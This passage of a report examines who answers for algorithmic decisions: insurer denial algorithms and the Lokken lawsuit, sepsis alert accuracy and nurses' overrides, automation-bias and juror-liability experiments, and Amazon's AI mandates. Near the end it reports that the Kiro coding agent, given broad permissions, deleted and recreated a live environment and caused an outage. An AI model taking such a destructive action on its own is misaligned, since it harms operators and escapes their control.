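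The 0.2% figure may not describe these patients well either. Potter reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refusals of prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of treatment), and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Those figures cover all insurers and many kinds of treatment. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9.6% of all refusals were wrong, a serious error rate even without counting refusals that nobody appealed.

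Appeals can also fail. Hennessy's mother lost two before a judge ordered the insurer to pay for her whole stay of almost three months, by which time the bill was nearly $40,000. Even a successful appeal may bring only a few more days of care. One former case manager told STAT that a supervisor directed her to request new medical records right after a patient won an appeal, and that naviHealth almost always issued another denial. The company says that repeated denials can be justified, for example when a new ramp makes it safe for a patient to go home.

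None of these figures measures the accuracy of nH Predict. In an appeal, reviewers look at a denial that a doctor has already signed and decide whether the patient qualified for care on a particular day. To find the error rate of the denials, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of them, including those that patients never appealed.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In Minnesota, his estate and several other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth Group, its insurance business and naviHealth. They allege that the companies used the nH Predict algorithm in place of medical professionals to deny care. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the allegations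 are unfounded (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two claims to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) reports that Tunheim also excused the patients from completing Medicare's appeals process first.

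Under the ruling, the case depends as much on the company's wording as on its conduct. Whether or not the forecasts were accurate, the patients could win by showing that software made decisions the company had promised to leave to people, and they could lose if doctors made the decisions. An insurer that had promised less in its documents might have avoided these claims.

UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument in its March *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth must hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how coordinators and medical directors are evaluated, paid and disciplined. The decision is right if extending care is how staff override the forecast, since a target that discourages coordinators from approving extensions sends more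 cases to the doctors who can refuse them.

The company must also produce documents about the design of nH Predict, its internal AI review board and the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. But the court refused the plaintiffs' request for the algorithm's source code, data and rules, which it considered irrelevant to a contract claim. The case may therefore reveal much more about how managers used the forecasts than about how accurate they were.

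The same order cites a 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which found that UnitedHealthcare's rate of prior-authorisation denials for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth. The rate rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This increase does not show that nH Predict was the cause. The rate includes rehabilitation hospitals, where the court accepted that UnitedHealth does not use the tool.

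The company also had rules, separate from the algorithm, that could have raised the rate. STAT found that until November 2023 naviHealth barred its front-line reviewers from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing-home residents and some people with dementia. The reviewers had to send these requests to doctors, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. The company disputes that and says the cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

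The patients' main theory is that members paid too much for insurance that did not include the human review they had been promised. In August 2026 UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents people from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the company had known about the patients' theory since 2023 and waited too long to raise this defence.

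The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to become a class action, which would cover everyone whose benefits the companies allegedly denied because of nH Predict. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, allows arguments about that request to continue into May 2027 and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. One of the patients, William Hull, has died, and in July *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to let his executors take his place.

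The suit is against three companies and 50 unidentified defendants, but it names no coordinator or medical director. Security Health Plan, Walter's insurer, is not a defendant either. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Coordinators have still taken some of the blame in person. Lynch remembered relatives screaming at her while she explained that she was only a messenger and that a doctor would make the decision.

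### Doctors who signed in batches

At Cigna, the alleged problem was the doctors' own review. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that a system called PxDx compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they did not match, a doctor could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

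Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody misses out on care because claims are reviewed after treatment. Patients may still receive an unexpected bill. Some patients sued the company in California in July 2023.

Timing records can expose a 1.2-second review, which is too short to be a real one. The alleged pressure at naviHealth would be harder to detect. Even if a medical director spent half an hour on a case and applied Medicare's criteria conscientiously, the coordinator's target could already have influenced whether the case reached a doctor and what the file contained.

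### Would a clinician's signature help?

Federal regulators addressed algorithms in a Medicare Advantage rule issued in April 2023 and effective in January 2024. The rule requires insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end care on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

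California went further for the plans it regulates with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law forbids AI tools to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves those decisions for a licensed physician or another competent health professional. It also forbids AI tools to base a determination solely on data about groups of patients. In 2025 Texas barred automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly", and Arizona passed a law requiring an insurer's medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment. Maryland adopted rules similar to California's.

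These state laws probably do not protect Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides them as it did most of the Lokken claims. naviHealth says that a doctor already makes every denial after an individual review. If that is true, the laws would not have required much change there either. Arizona's rule would affect a system like PxDx more, because nobody can personally review a claim in 1.2 seconds.

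The Texas wording might apply more broadly, but it is unclear whether software has "partly" made a denial when its forecast set the date of the review and a target discouraged the coordinator from approving more days. An insurer would say that the doctor alone made the denial.

Rules about doctors' pay would not solve this problem either. UnitedHealth Group has offered documents to show that it did not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approved or denied. That is an important safeguard, but the 1% goal applied to the coordinators below the directors.

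A more direct law would forbid insurers to judge staff by how closely patients' stays match a forecast. It could still allow them to track lengths of stay across the company, where chance matters less and an unusual pattern might reveal waste. Regulators could also review random samples of denials, including those nobody appealed, and look for cases where a coordinator recommended more care. naviHealth loosened its restrictions on admissions in November 2023, shortly before federal audits were due to begin. It attributes the change to an internal review, but the timing suggests that the coming audits may have contributed.

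## Nurses and doctors who answer for following or overruling hospital alerts

Laws such as California's SB 1120 limit how insurers use algorithms to refuse care, but they do not cover software that prompts hospital staff to give it. In June 2023, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, told The Wall Street Journal about an alert that had flagged one of her patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says she believed hospital rules required her to follow a protocol for every flagged patient. She needed a doctor's approval to depart from the protocol, and could face discipline if she departed from it wrongly. She drew the patient's blood, although this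 could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

UC Davis gave the newspaper a milder account, saying that the protocols are recommended rather than required, that nurses who disagree should use their judgment and contact the doctor, and that it does not discipline them for overriding an alert unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care". In both accounts, a nurse who doubts an alert has to involve a doctor. The accounts differ on what Beebe risked, but a nurse who cannot predict how a manager will judge an override may well follow the alert whichever account is right.

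Hospitals seem to have different rules on overriding AI. In a survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those nurses, 17% could override the software, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns for tighter limits on such tools, so these figures are better evidence that strict rules exist than of how common they are.

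Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused an order to treat a patient flagged by a sepsis alert with intravenous fluids. He told Scientific American, in *AI enters the exam room*, that the patient was an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and that the charge nurse told him to start the fluids because the protocol required it. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that its AI tools support staff judgment and do not replace it.

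Complying with a false alert cost Beebe's patient a blood test, but it might have killed Hart's.

### How often the alerts are right

Two figures describe an alert's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the software flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, which is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to believe an alert.

The first version of the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, performed poorly when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians had often acted already, and the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had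 not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000 stays.

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when clinicians began treating it. A model built that way is trained to predict cases that doctors have already noticed.

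Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts the 2021 results and the results from two of these systems into approximate numbers per 1,000 visits.

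| Per 1,000 visits | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, Michigan | Version 2, MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 18 |
| Patients flagged | 181 | 189 | 54 |
| Correctly flagged | 22 | 25 | 11 |
| Falsely flagged | 159 | 164 | 43 |
| Cases missed | 44 | 16 | 7 |

The two Michigan columns are not a fair comparison of the versions, because the studies defined sepsis differently and used different thresholds. Wong and colleagues compared the versions on the same patients. Of the patients the new version flagged, 13 to 26% had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old version, so the new one gave roughly half as many false alarms for each case found. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

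Even at MetroHealth, where the model was best at telling patients with the condition from those without it, false alerts far outnumber correct ones. Real cases are so rare, as Patriot's targets were, that wrongly flagging only about 4% of the other patients is enough to cause this.

These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and may flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting at three hospitals around Boston. They found that 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one. These hospitals used the generic version of the model, and tuning it to their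 own patients would probably have helped.

Hospitals often mute alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model for predicting sepsis was little better than chance at identifying which patients were about to develop it. An early false alarm could mute a later, correct one. Hospitals may have to choose between exhausting nurses with alerts and muting some important ones.

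Staff complaints can be useful evidence of problems with alerts. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

### Why a mostly wrong alert can deserve a response

A nurse who ignores every alert because most are false will eventually miss a patient who is dying. If 12% of alerts are correct, staff check about 7.3 patients unnecessarily for every case of sepsis they find (0.88 / 0.12 ≈ 7.3). Checking is still worthwhile if the benefit of catching a case is more than about 7.3 times the harm of an unnecessary check. A blood test easily meets that standard for most patients, since early treatment of sepsis saves lives. Beebe had reason to think that her patient's chance of sepsis was well below 12%, but even then the protocol may have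 been a sensible default. Giving rapid fluids to someone with failing kidneys is harder to justify, because the treatment itself can be dangerous.

Some evidence also suggests that alerts save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service. After accounting for existing trends, it found a significant fall in deaths at two of the three hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening. One of the three groups used a paper form to screen patients, so some of the benefit may come from looking for sepsis systematically, with or without software.

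Randomised trials have mostly measured how fast patients get treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1, compared with 22.5). In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

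A trial of another kind of alert did find fewer deaths. Software read patients' heart tracings and warned doctors about those at high risk. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients whose doctors received warnings died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% of those whose doctors did not. This was a secondary result with a very wide margin of error, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

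Hospital managers can reasonably argue that an alert nobody has to answer would achieve little. The most relevant evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert used at five American hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. They may have confirmed the clearest cases first, or been slower on shifts when care was also worse in other ways.

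Clinicians using TREWS also rejected most of its alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts but confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated. If TREWS does save lives, it does so with clinicians free to disagree with it. Its record therefore supports a duty to examine a flagged patient promptly, but not a duty to start treatment that the clinician thinks is dangerous.

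Even a randomised trial may not show whether requiring staff to respond to alerts has a benefit of its own. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out a trial on 45 hospital wards that compared alerts hidden from staff with alerts that a nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge. That design tests the alerts and the duty to respond together. Separating their effects would require a third group of wards, where staff saw the alerts but did not have to acknowledge them.

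### Doctors given wrong advice

A right to disagree does little for clinicians who do not notice the error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

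Experience clearly helped, but the best group was still wrong more than half the time. The gap overstates the damage, however, because correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair. A comparison with radiologists who had no suggestions would be more informative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. In the same review, correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, so withholding AI altogether could do more harm than its errors.

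Clinicians may also be unaware that AI advice influences them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier trial in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but its misleading advice was associated with nearly half of their remaining errors. All the clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

Newer work tests ways to reduce over-reliance on chatbots. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. The researchers had put a clinically significant error in each of three recommendations. The design resembles that of the experiments with aircraft and drones, except that some doctors also received warnings. They saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test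 and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an estimate of the recommendation's accuracy. The estimate was the average from three language models of different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All the doctors had been trained in using AI, so the trial shows that training had left room for improvement, but not how much it had helped. Every doctor was also exposed to the wrong advice, so the trial cannot show how much that advice reduced their accuracy.

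Doctors usually have no sign of which particular recommendation to distrust, and the warnings gave them one. But three models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer could make doctors even less likely to check it. Hospitals would need to know how often wrong answers get a green light before relying on the lights.

### How jurors judge a doctor who overrules the AI

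When a patient is harmed, the doctor may also have to defend the decision in court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might judge such decisions. They recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356, excluding the others mainly because they had misunderstood the story. Each person read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer, whose AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version.

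Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher scores suggest a lower risk of liability.

| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Patient received the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Each row compares doctors who gave the same dose. Overruling the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the nonstandard dose lowered it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore rated lower than one who gave the nonstandard dose on its advice.

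Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They report that the American results replicated, and the pattern did, but the effect was much smaller. When the treatment was the same, overruling the AI lowered Americans' ratings by 0.42 points, about a third of the original drop. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the effect may never have been quite so large. The difference may also arise because the new study worded its question differently and asked people to imagine themselves as jurors.

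Radiologists face a similar risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Bernstein warns that a radiologist who misses an abnormality that AI detected could fare worse in court than one who misses it without using AI.

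How the radiologist uses the AI also affects whether jurors blame them. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026, in which mock jurors considered two versions of a malpractice case. In both, AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. *Medical malpractice and AI*, in Radiology Business, reports that 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice.

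The second reading made jurors less likely to blame the radiologist, but it did not help the patient. Reading every scan twice takes time, and employers often buy AI to save time. An employer that allows only one reading increases the risk that jurors will blame its radiologists, who may have had no say in that decision.

In all these experiments, someone had already been harmed. A radiologist who follows a false alarm may cause an unnecessary scan, but few patients would sue over that. Clinicians therefore have more to fear from dismissing a correct alert than from following a false one.

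But a doctor who is confident that the advice is dangerous may still reduce the legal risk by rejecting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that following the advice would harm the patient 40% of the time and overruling it 10%. If harm occurred, a jury would find against the doctor 30% of the time for following the advice and 60% for overruling it. The chance of losing a case is then 12% for following (0.4 × 0.3) and 6% for overruling (0.1 × 0.6). Tobia and colleagues also point out that preventing harm can outweigh the legal advantage of following the advice.

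### Could the law come to require AI?

American courts have traditionally asked whether a doctor showed the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. This is the standard of care, and each side usually calls experts to testify about it. Some states now ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion is often decisive.

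Some legal scholars conclude that the safest use of AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they worry that this wastes the technology, since an AI that is better than doctors will sometimes disagree with them. The mock-juror results suggest that following unusual advice may be less legally risky than these scholars fear.

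The same standard could penalise doctors for not using AI. If most hospitals adopt a tool and most doctors consult it, an expert can testify that a competent doctor would have done so too. Tobia and colleagues found that people's views of what most doctors would do followed the same pattern as their views of what was reasonable, and they predict that the incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use spreads. A small sample of German doctors rated accepting a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice (6.07) about as highly as accepting the standard one (6.03), which may mean this shift has already begun there.

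Clinicians can be required to consult AI without being required to obey it. If most of a sepsis model's alerts are false, competent practice could well mean examining every patient it flags and recording why treatment was or was not needed, but it can hardly mean treating them all. A court or a hospital's disciplinary panel might nevertheless treat the protocol itself as the standard. In that case, UC Davis's assurance that it disciplines nurses only for overrides that blatantly violate standards of care would protect them much less than it seems to.

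### Who sets the alarm

Hospitals usually say the clinician decides. UC Davis told the newspaper that "ultimate decision-making authority" rests with doctors and nurses, and the health company Kaiser Permanente gave Scientific American a similar answer. But Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser, said hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and estimated that about half were false. Kaiser says it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

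Developers tend to describe their products as decision support. Janhonen and colleagues object that if nobody can assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available, the software has in effect replaced the human decision, and assigning responsibility becomes impossible. Their first point is fair, but responsibility can still be assigned because people make several identifiable decisions before an alert reaches a nurse.

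Epic suggests an alert threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation of its second sepsis model and leaves the final choice to the hospital. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copies another's setting could therefore miss many more cases or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms. The managers who choose the threshold and write the protocol can see the error rates or insist on measuring them, so they are better placed than Beebe was to answer for a false alert. The developer should answer for any accuracy claims that turn out to be wrong.

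Nurses' unions want a say in these choices and protection for nurses who disagree. In its *National Nurse* magazine (2024), National Nurses United demands that nurses be able to override AI when clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The union contract at UC Davis offers a weaker right, to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduces new technology.

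Beebe, who is also a union representative, used that right in 2023 when UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. She says managers had few clear answers about how it would work on different body types or how quickly nurses had to respond. The hospital went ahead with the trial, then dropped the device after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors. There is no sign that the discussion led to that decision. In New York, nurses complained to the City Council in November 2025 that hospitals were spending money on AI while wards were short of staff. About 15,000 nurses went on strike in January 2026, demanding safer staffing and workplace protections.

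A right to override would have helped Beebe and Hart, who each knew something about the patient that made them doubt the alert. It would do less for nurses who don't doubt the alerts. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told The Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. These nurses would gain more from a contract that required hospitals to disclose how often the alerts are wrong, and for which patients.

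Software can also draw on what nurses notice. CONCERN, a warning system developed at Columbia University, estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on them and from notes such as "seems off". Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN's developers tested it in a randomised trial published in 2025 and credit it with faster treatment and fewer deaths. Because the score draws on the nurse's judgment, it is not an independent check on it. But it can give a nurse's unease some weight with a doctor, whereas Hart's objection carried weight only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

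## Employers that require staff to use generative AI

Many office employers now require staff to use generative AI (software that produces text or code on request) somewhere in their work. This duty is looser than a hospital protocol that sets out how nurses must respond to a sepsis alert about one patient. A draft email or a block of code isn't usually called a recommendation, but it serves as one, because a worker who submits it unchanged has accepted the software's suggestion and will have to answer for it.

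Technology companies led in requiring staff to use AI in 2025. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now "a baseline expectation" and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should count in staff assessments. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools and had fired those who missed the deadline without a good reason.

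Amazon's policy has the most detailed public record. In November 2025 the company told its engineers that it did not plan to support more AI coding tools from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). It wanted them to use its own tool, Kiro, which can also make changes by itself. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking their use. Some staff resented having to use Kiro instead of rivals such as Claude Code, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*. Amazon eventually relented and allowed the rival tools, Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

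### Using the tool and accepting its output

On paper, Amazon's weekly target for using Kiro is mild, and it does not require engineers to accept what the AI produces. An engineer could meet it by asking Kiro one question and ignoring the answer.

Amazon staff seem to have felt pressure to use AI even though the company told them that the amount they used would not affect their performance reviews. Several suspected that managers were watching their use anyway, Fortune (2026) reports. Some set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal leaderboard called Kirorank, which counted tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Amazon said the leaderboard was never an approved tool and shut it down. A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 staff, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is roughly 700 million tokens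 per person, far more than anyone could read, although agents rereading the same files probably account for much of it.

Employees who run agents on pointless tasks comply with a mandate without relying on the AI. Usage targets can therefore produce fake use as well as over-reliance, and an employer cannot tell the two apart from a high usage figure.

Amazon's engineering leaders accepted part of this criticism in a memo that Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. They called measures such as token counts and numbers of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. They wrote that if AI does not help with an engineer's work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that the engineer should document the reasons and tell a manager. This gives engineers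 a stronger right to refuse than any the coordinators at naviHealth describe.

But the same memo keeps the measures on the grounds that they correlate well with results. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the memo describes people who neither adopt AI nor raise their output as "falling behind", and that it leaves unclear whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions. The memo also advises managers to find out why the lowest 10% of AI users are not using it effectively, although some people will always be in that group, even if they have sensible reasons for using AI less.

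The correlation between AI use and output is weaker evidence for requiring AI use than it seems, because teams whose work suits AI will both use it more and gain more from it. Requiring other teams to use it as much may achieve much less. If managers measure output partly by counting code changes, a tool that writes code will also raise the count regardless of the code's quality.

### When checking takes as long as writing

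Output targets can turn a duty to use AI into a duty to accept its work, because they determine how much time is left for checking. Suppose a briefing contains 20 factual claims and takes an expert two hours to research and write. With AI, the expert spends 10 minutes on instructions and gets a draft in which each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong. About a third of drafts will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). If repairing a faulty draft takes half an hour, repairs add an average of 10 minutes per briefing. The total in minutes, where c is the time needed to check one claim, is

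10 + 20c + 10

| Time to check each claim | Total with AI | Saving on two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 120 minutes | none |
| 6 minutes | 140 minutes | 20 minutes lost |

Five minutes is a short time to find a source, read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the claim. An author who did the research has already read the sources and does much of the checking while writing. Someone who starts from a finished draft has to read the sources afterwards and also notice what the draft leaves out, which checking one claim at a time will not reveal. Checking is much quicker when a draft links each claim to the exact passage it is based on, or when the work is code that an engineer can test by running it.

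Now suppose a manager sees that drafting takes only minutes and raises the target from four briefings per eight-hour day to eight. Each briefing gets an hour, which leaves 50 minutes after the instructions. At four minutes per claim, the expert can check 12 of the 20 claims, with almost no time left to correct errors. Over a day, 64 claims go out unchecked, and on average one or two of them are wrong. The new target in effect requires the expert to accept some of the AI's output unchecked.

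An employee who saves time by using AI may also leave the checking to colleagues. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Lütke complained in September 2026 about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to review. If an author saves 20 minutes but two colleagues each spend an extra 15 minutes on the result, the company loses 10 minutes, even though the author's own figures improve.

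There is some sign of these drawbacks in practice. An Amazon developer called Dina said that Kiro often produced faulty code, which she had to correct or undo and start again (Bansal, 2026, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*). She and many of her colleagues did not think it made them much faster. Her account is from March, and coding tools have improved a lot since then. The monitoring company ActivTrak studied 164,000 workers and found that time on email and messaging more than doubled after people adopted AI, while uninterrupted work, which careful checking requires, fell by 9% (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). However, people may have adopted AI just as their jobs were getting busier.

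### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed in part of mainland China. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. They said engineers had let Kiro change the system, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and had prompted no customer inquiries, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change.

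By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts, so an engineer can normally read its plan and refuse. Amazon told the newspaper that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and a senior employee said that the engineers had let the AI resolve the problem "without intervention". Neither remark establishes whether anyone saw the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out. Approving the plan without thinking would be a clear case of automation bias. If Kiro never displayed the plan, the fault was instead letting the tool work unsupervised, and possibly several people shared it. Amazon has not published its internal report on the outage, which might answer this.

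Amazon would normally require a second person to approve the change, but nobody else did. Employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineer in this case did not need a second approval, so Kiro did not need one either.

Permissions designed for people rely partly on most engineers hesitating before they delete a working system to fix a small problem, although Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. "User error" is also an odd label for a permission that was broader than expected, since engineers do not necessarily set their own permissions. The label protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, much as a moral crumple zone would, although Amazon did not name the engineer or mention any discipline.

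After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Both changes are sensible. The peer review requirement corrects a fault in how the company had organised the work, which is hard to reconcile with blaming the user alone.

The case is much weaker evidence that usage targets cause accidents. Amazon wanted most developers to use AI every week, but there is no public evidence that anyone told this engineer to use Kiro for this repair or to leave it unsupervised. The target did not make that choice compulsory, though it may have made it feel normal.

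### Advice from an outdated wiki

A second incident, in March 2026, is closer to the cases of nurses and Patriot crews because a person acted on wrong advice. Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. Amazon acknowledged that in one of them an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said none of the failures involved code written by AI.

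This was probably the failure of 2 March, which led to about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors. An internal review identified Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the main contributors, according to Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders*. NDTV reports that a second failure, on 5 March, led to 6.3 million lost orders, and that internal documents attributed it to a change someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon says AI played no part in the second failure.

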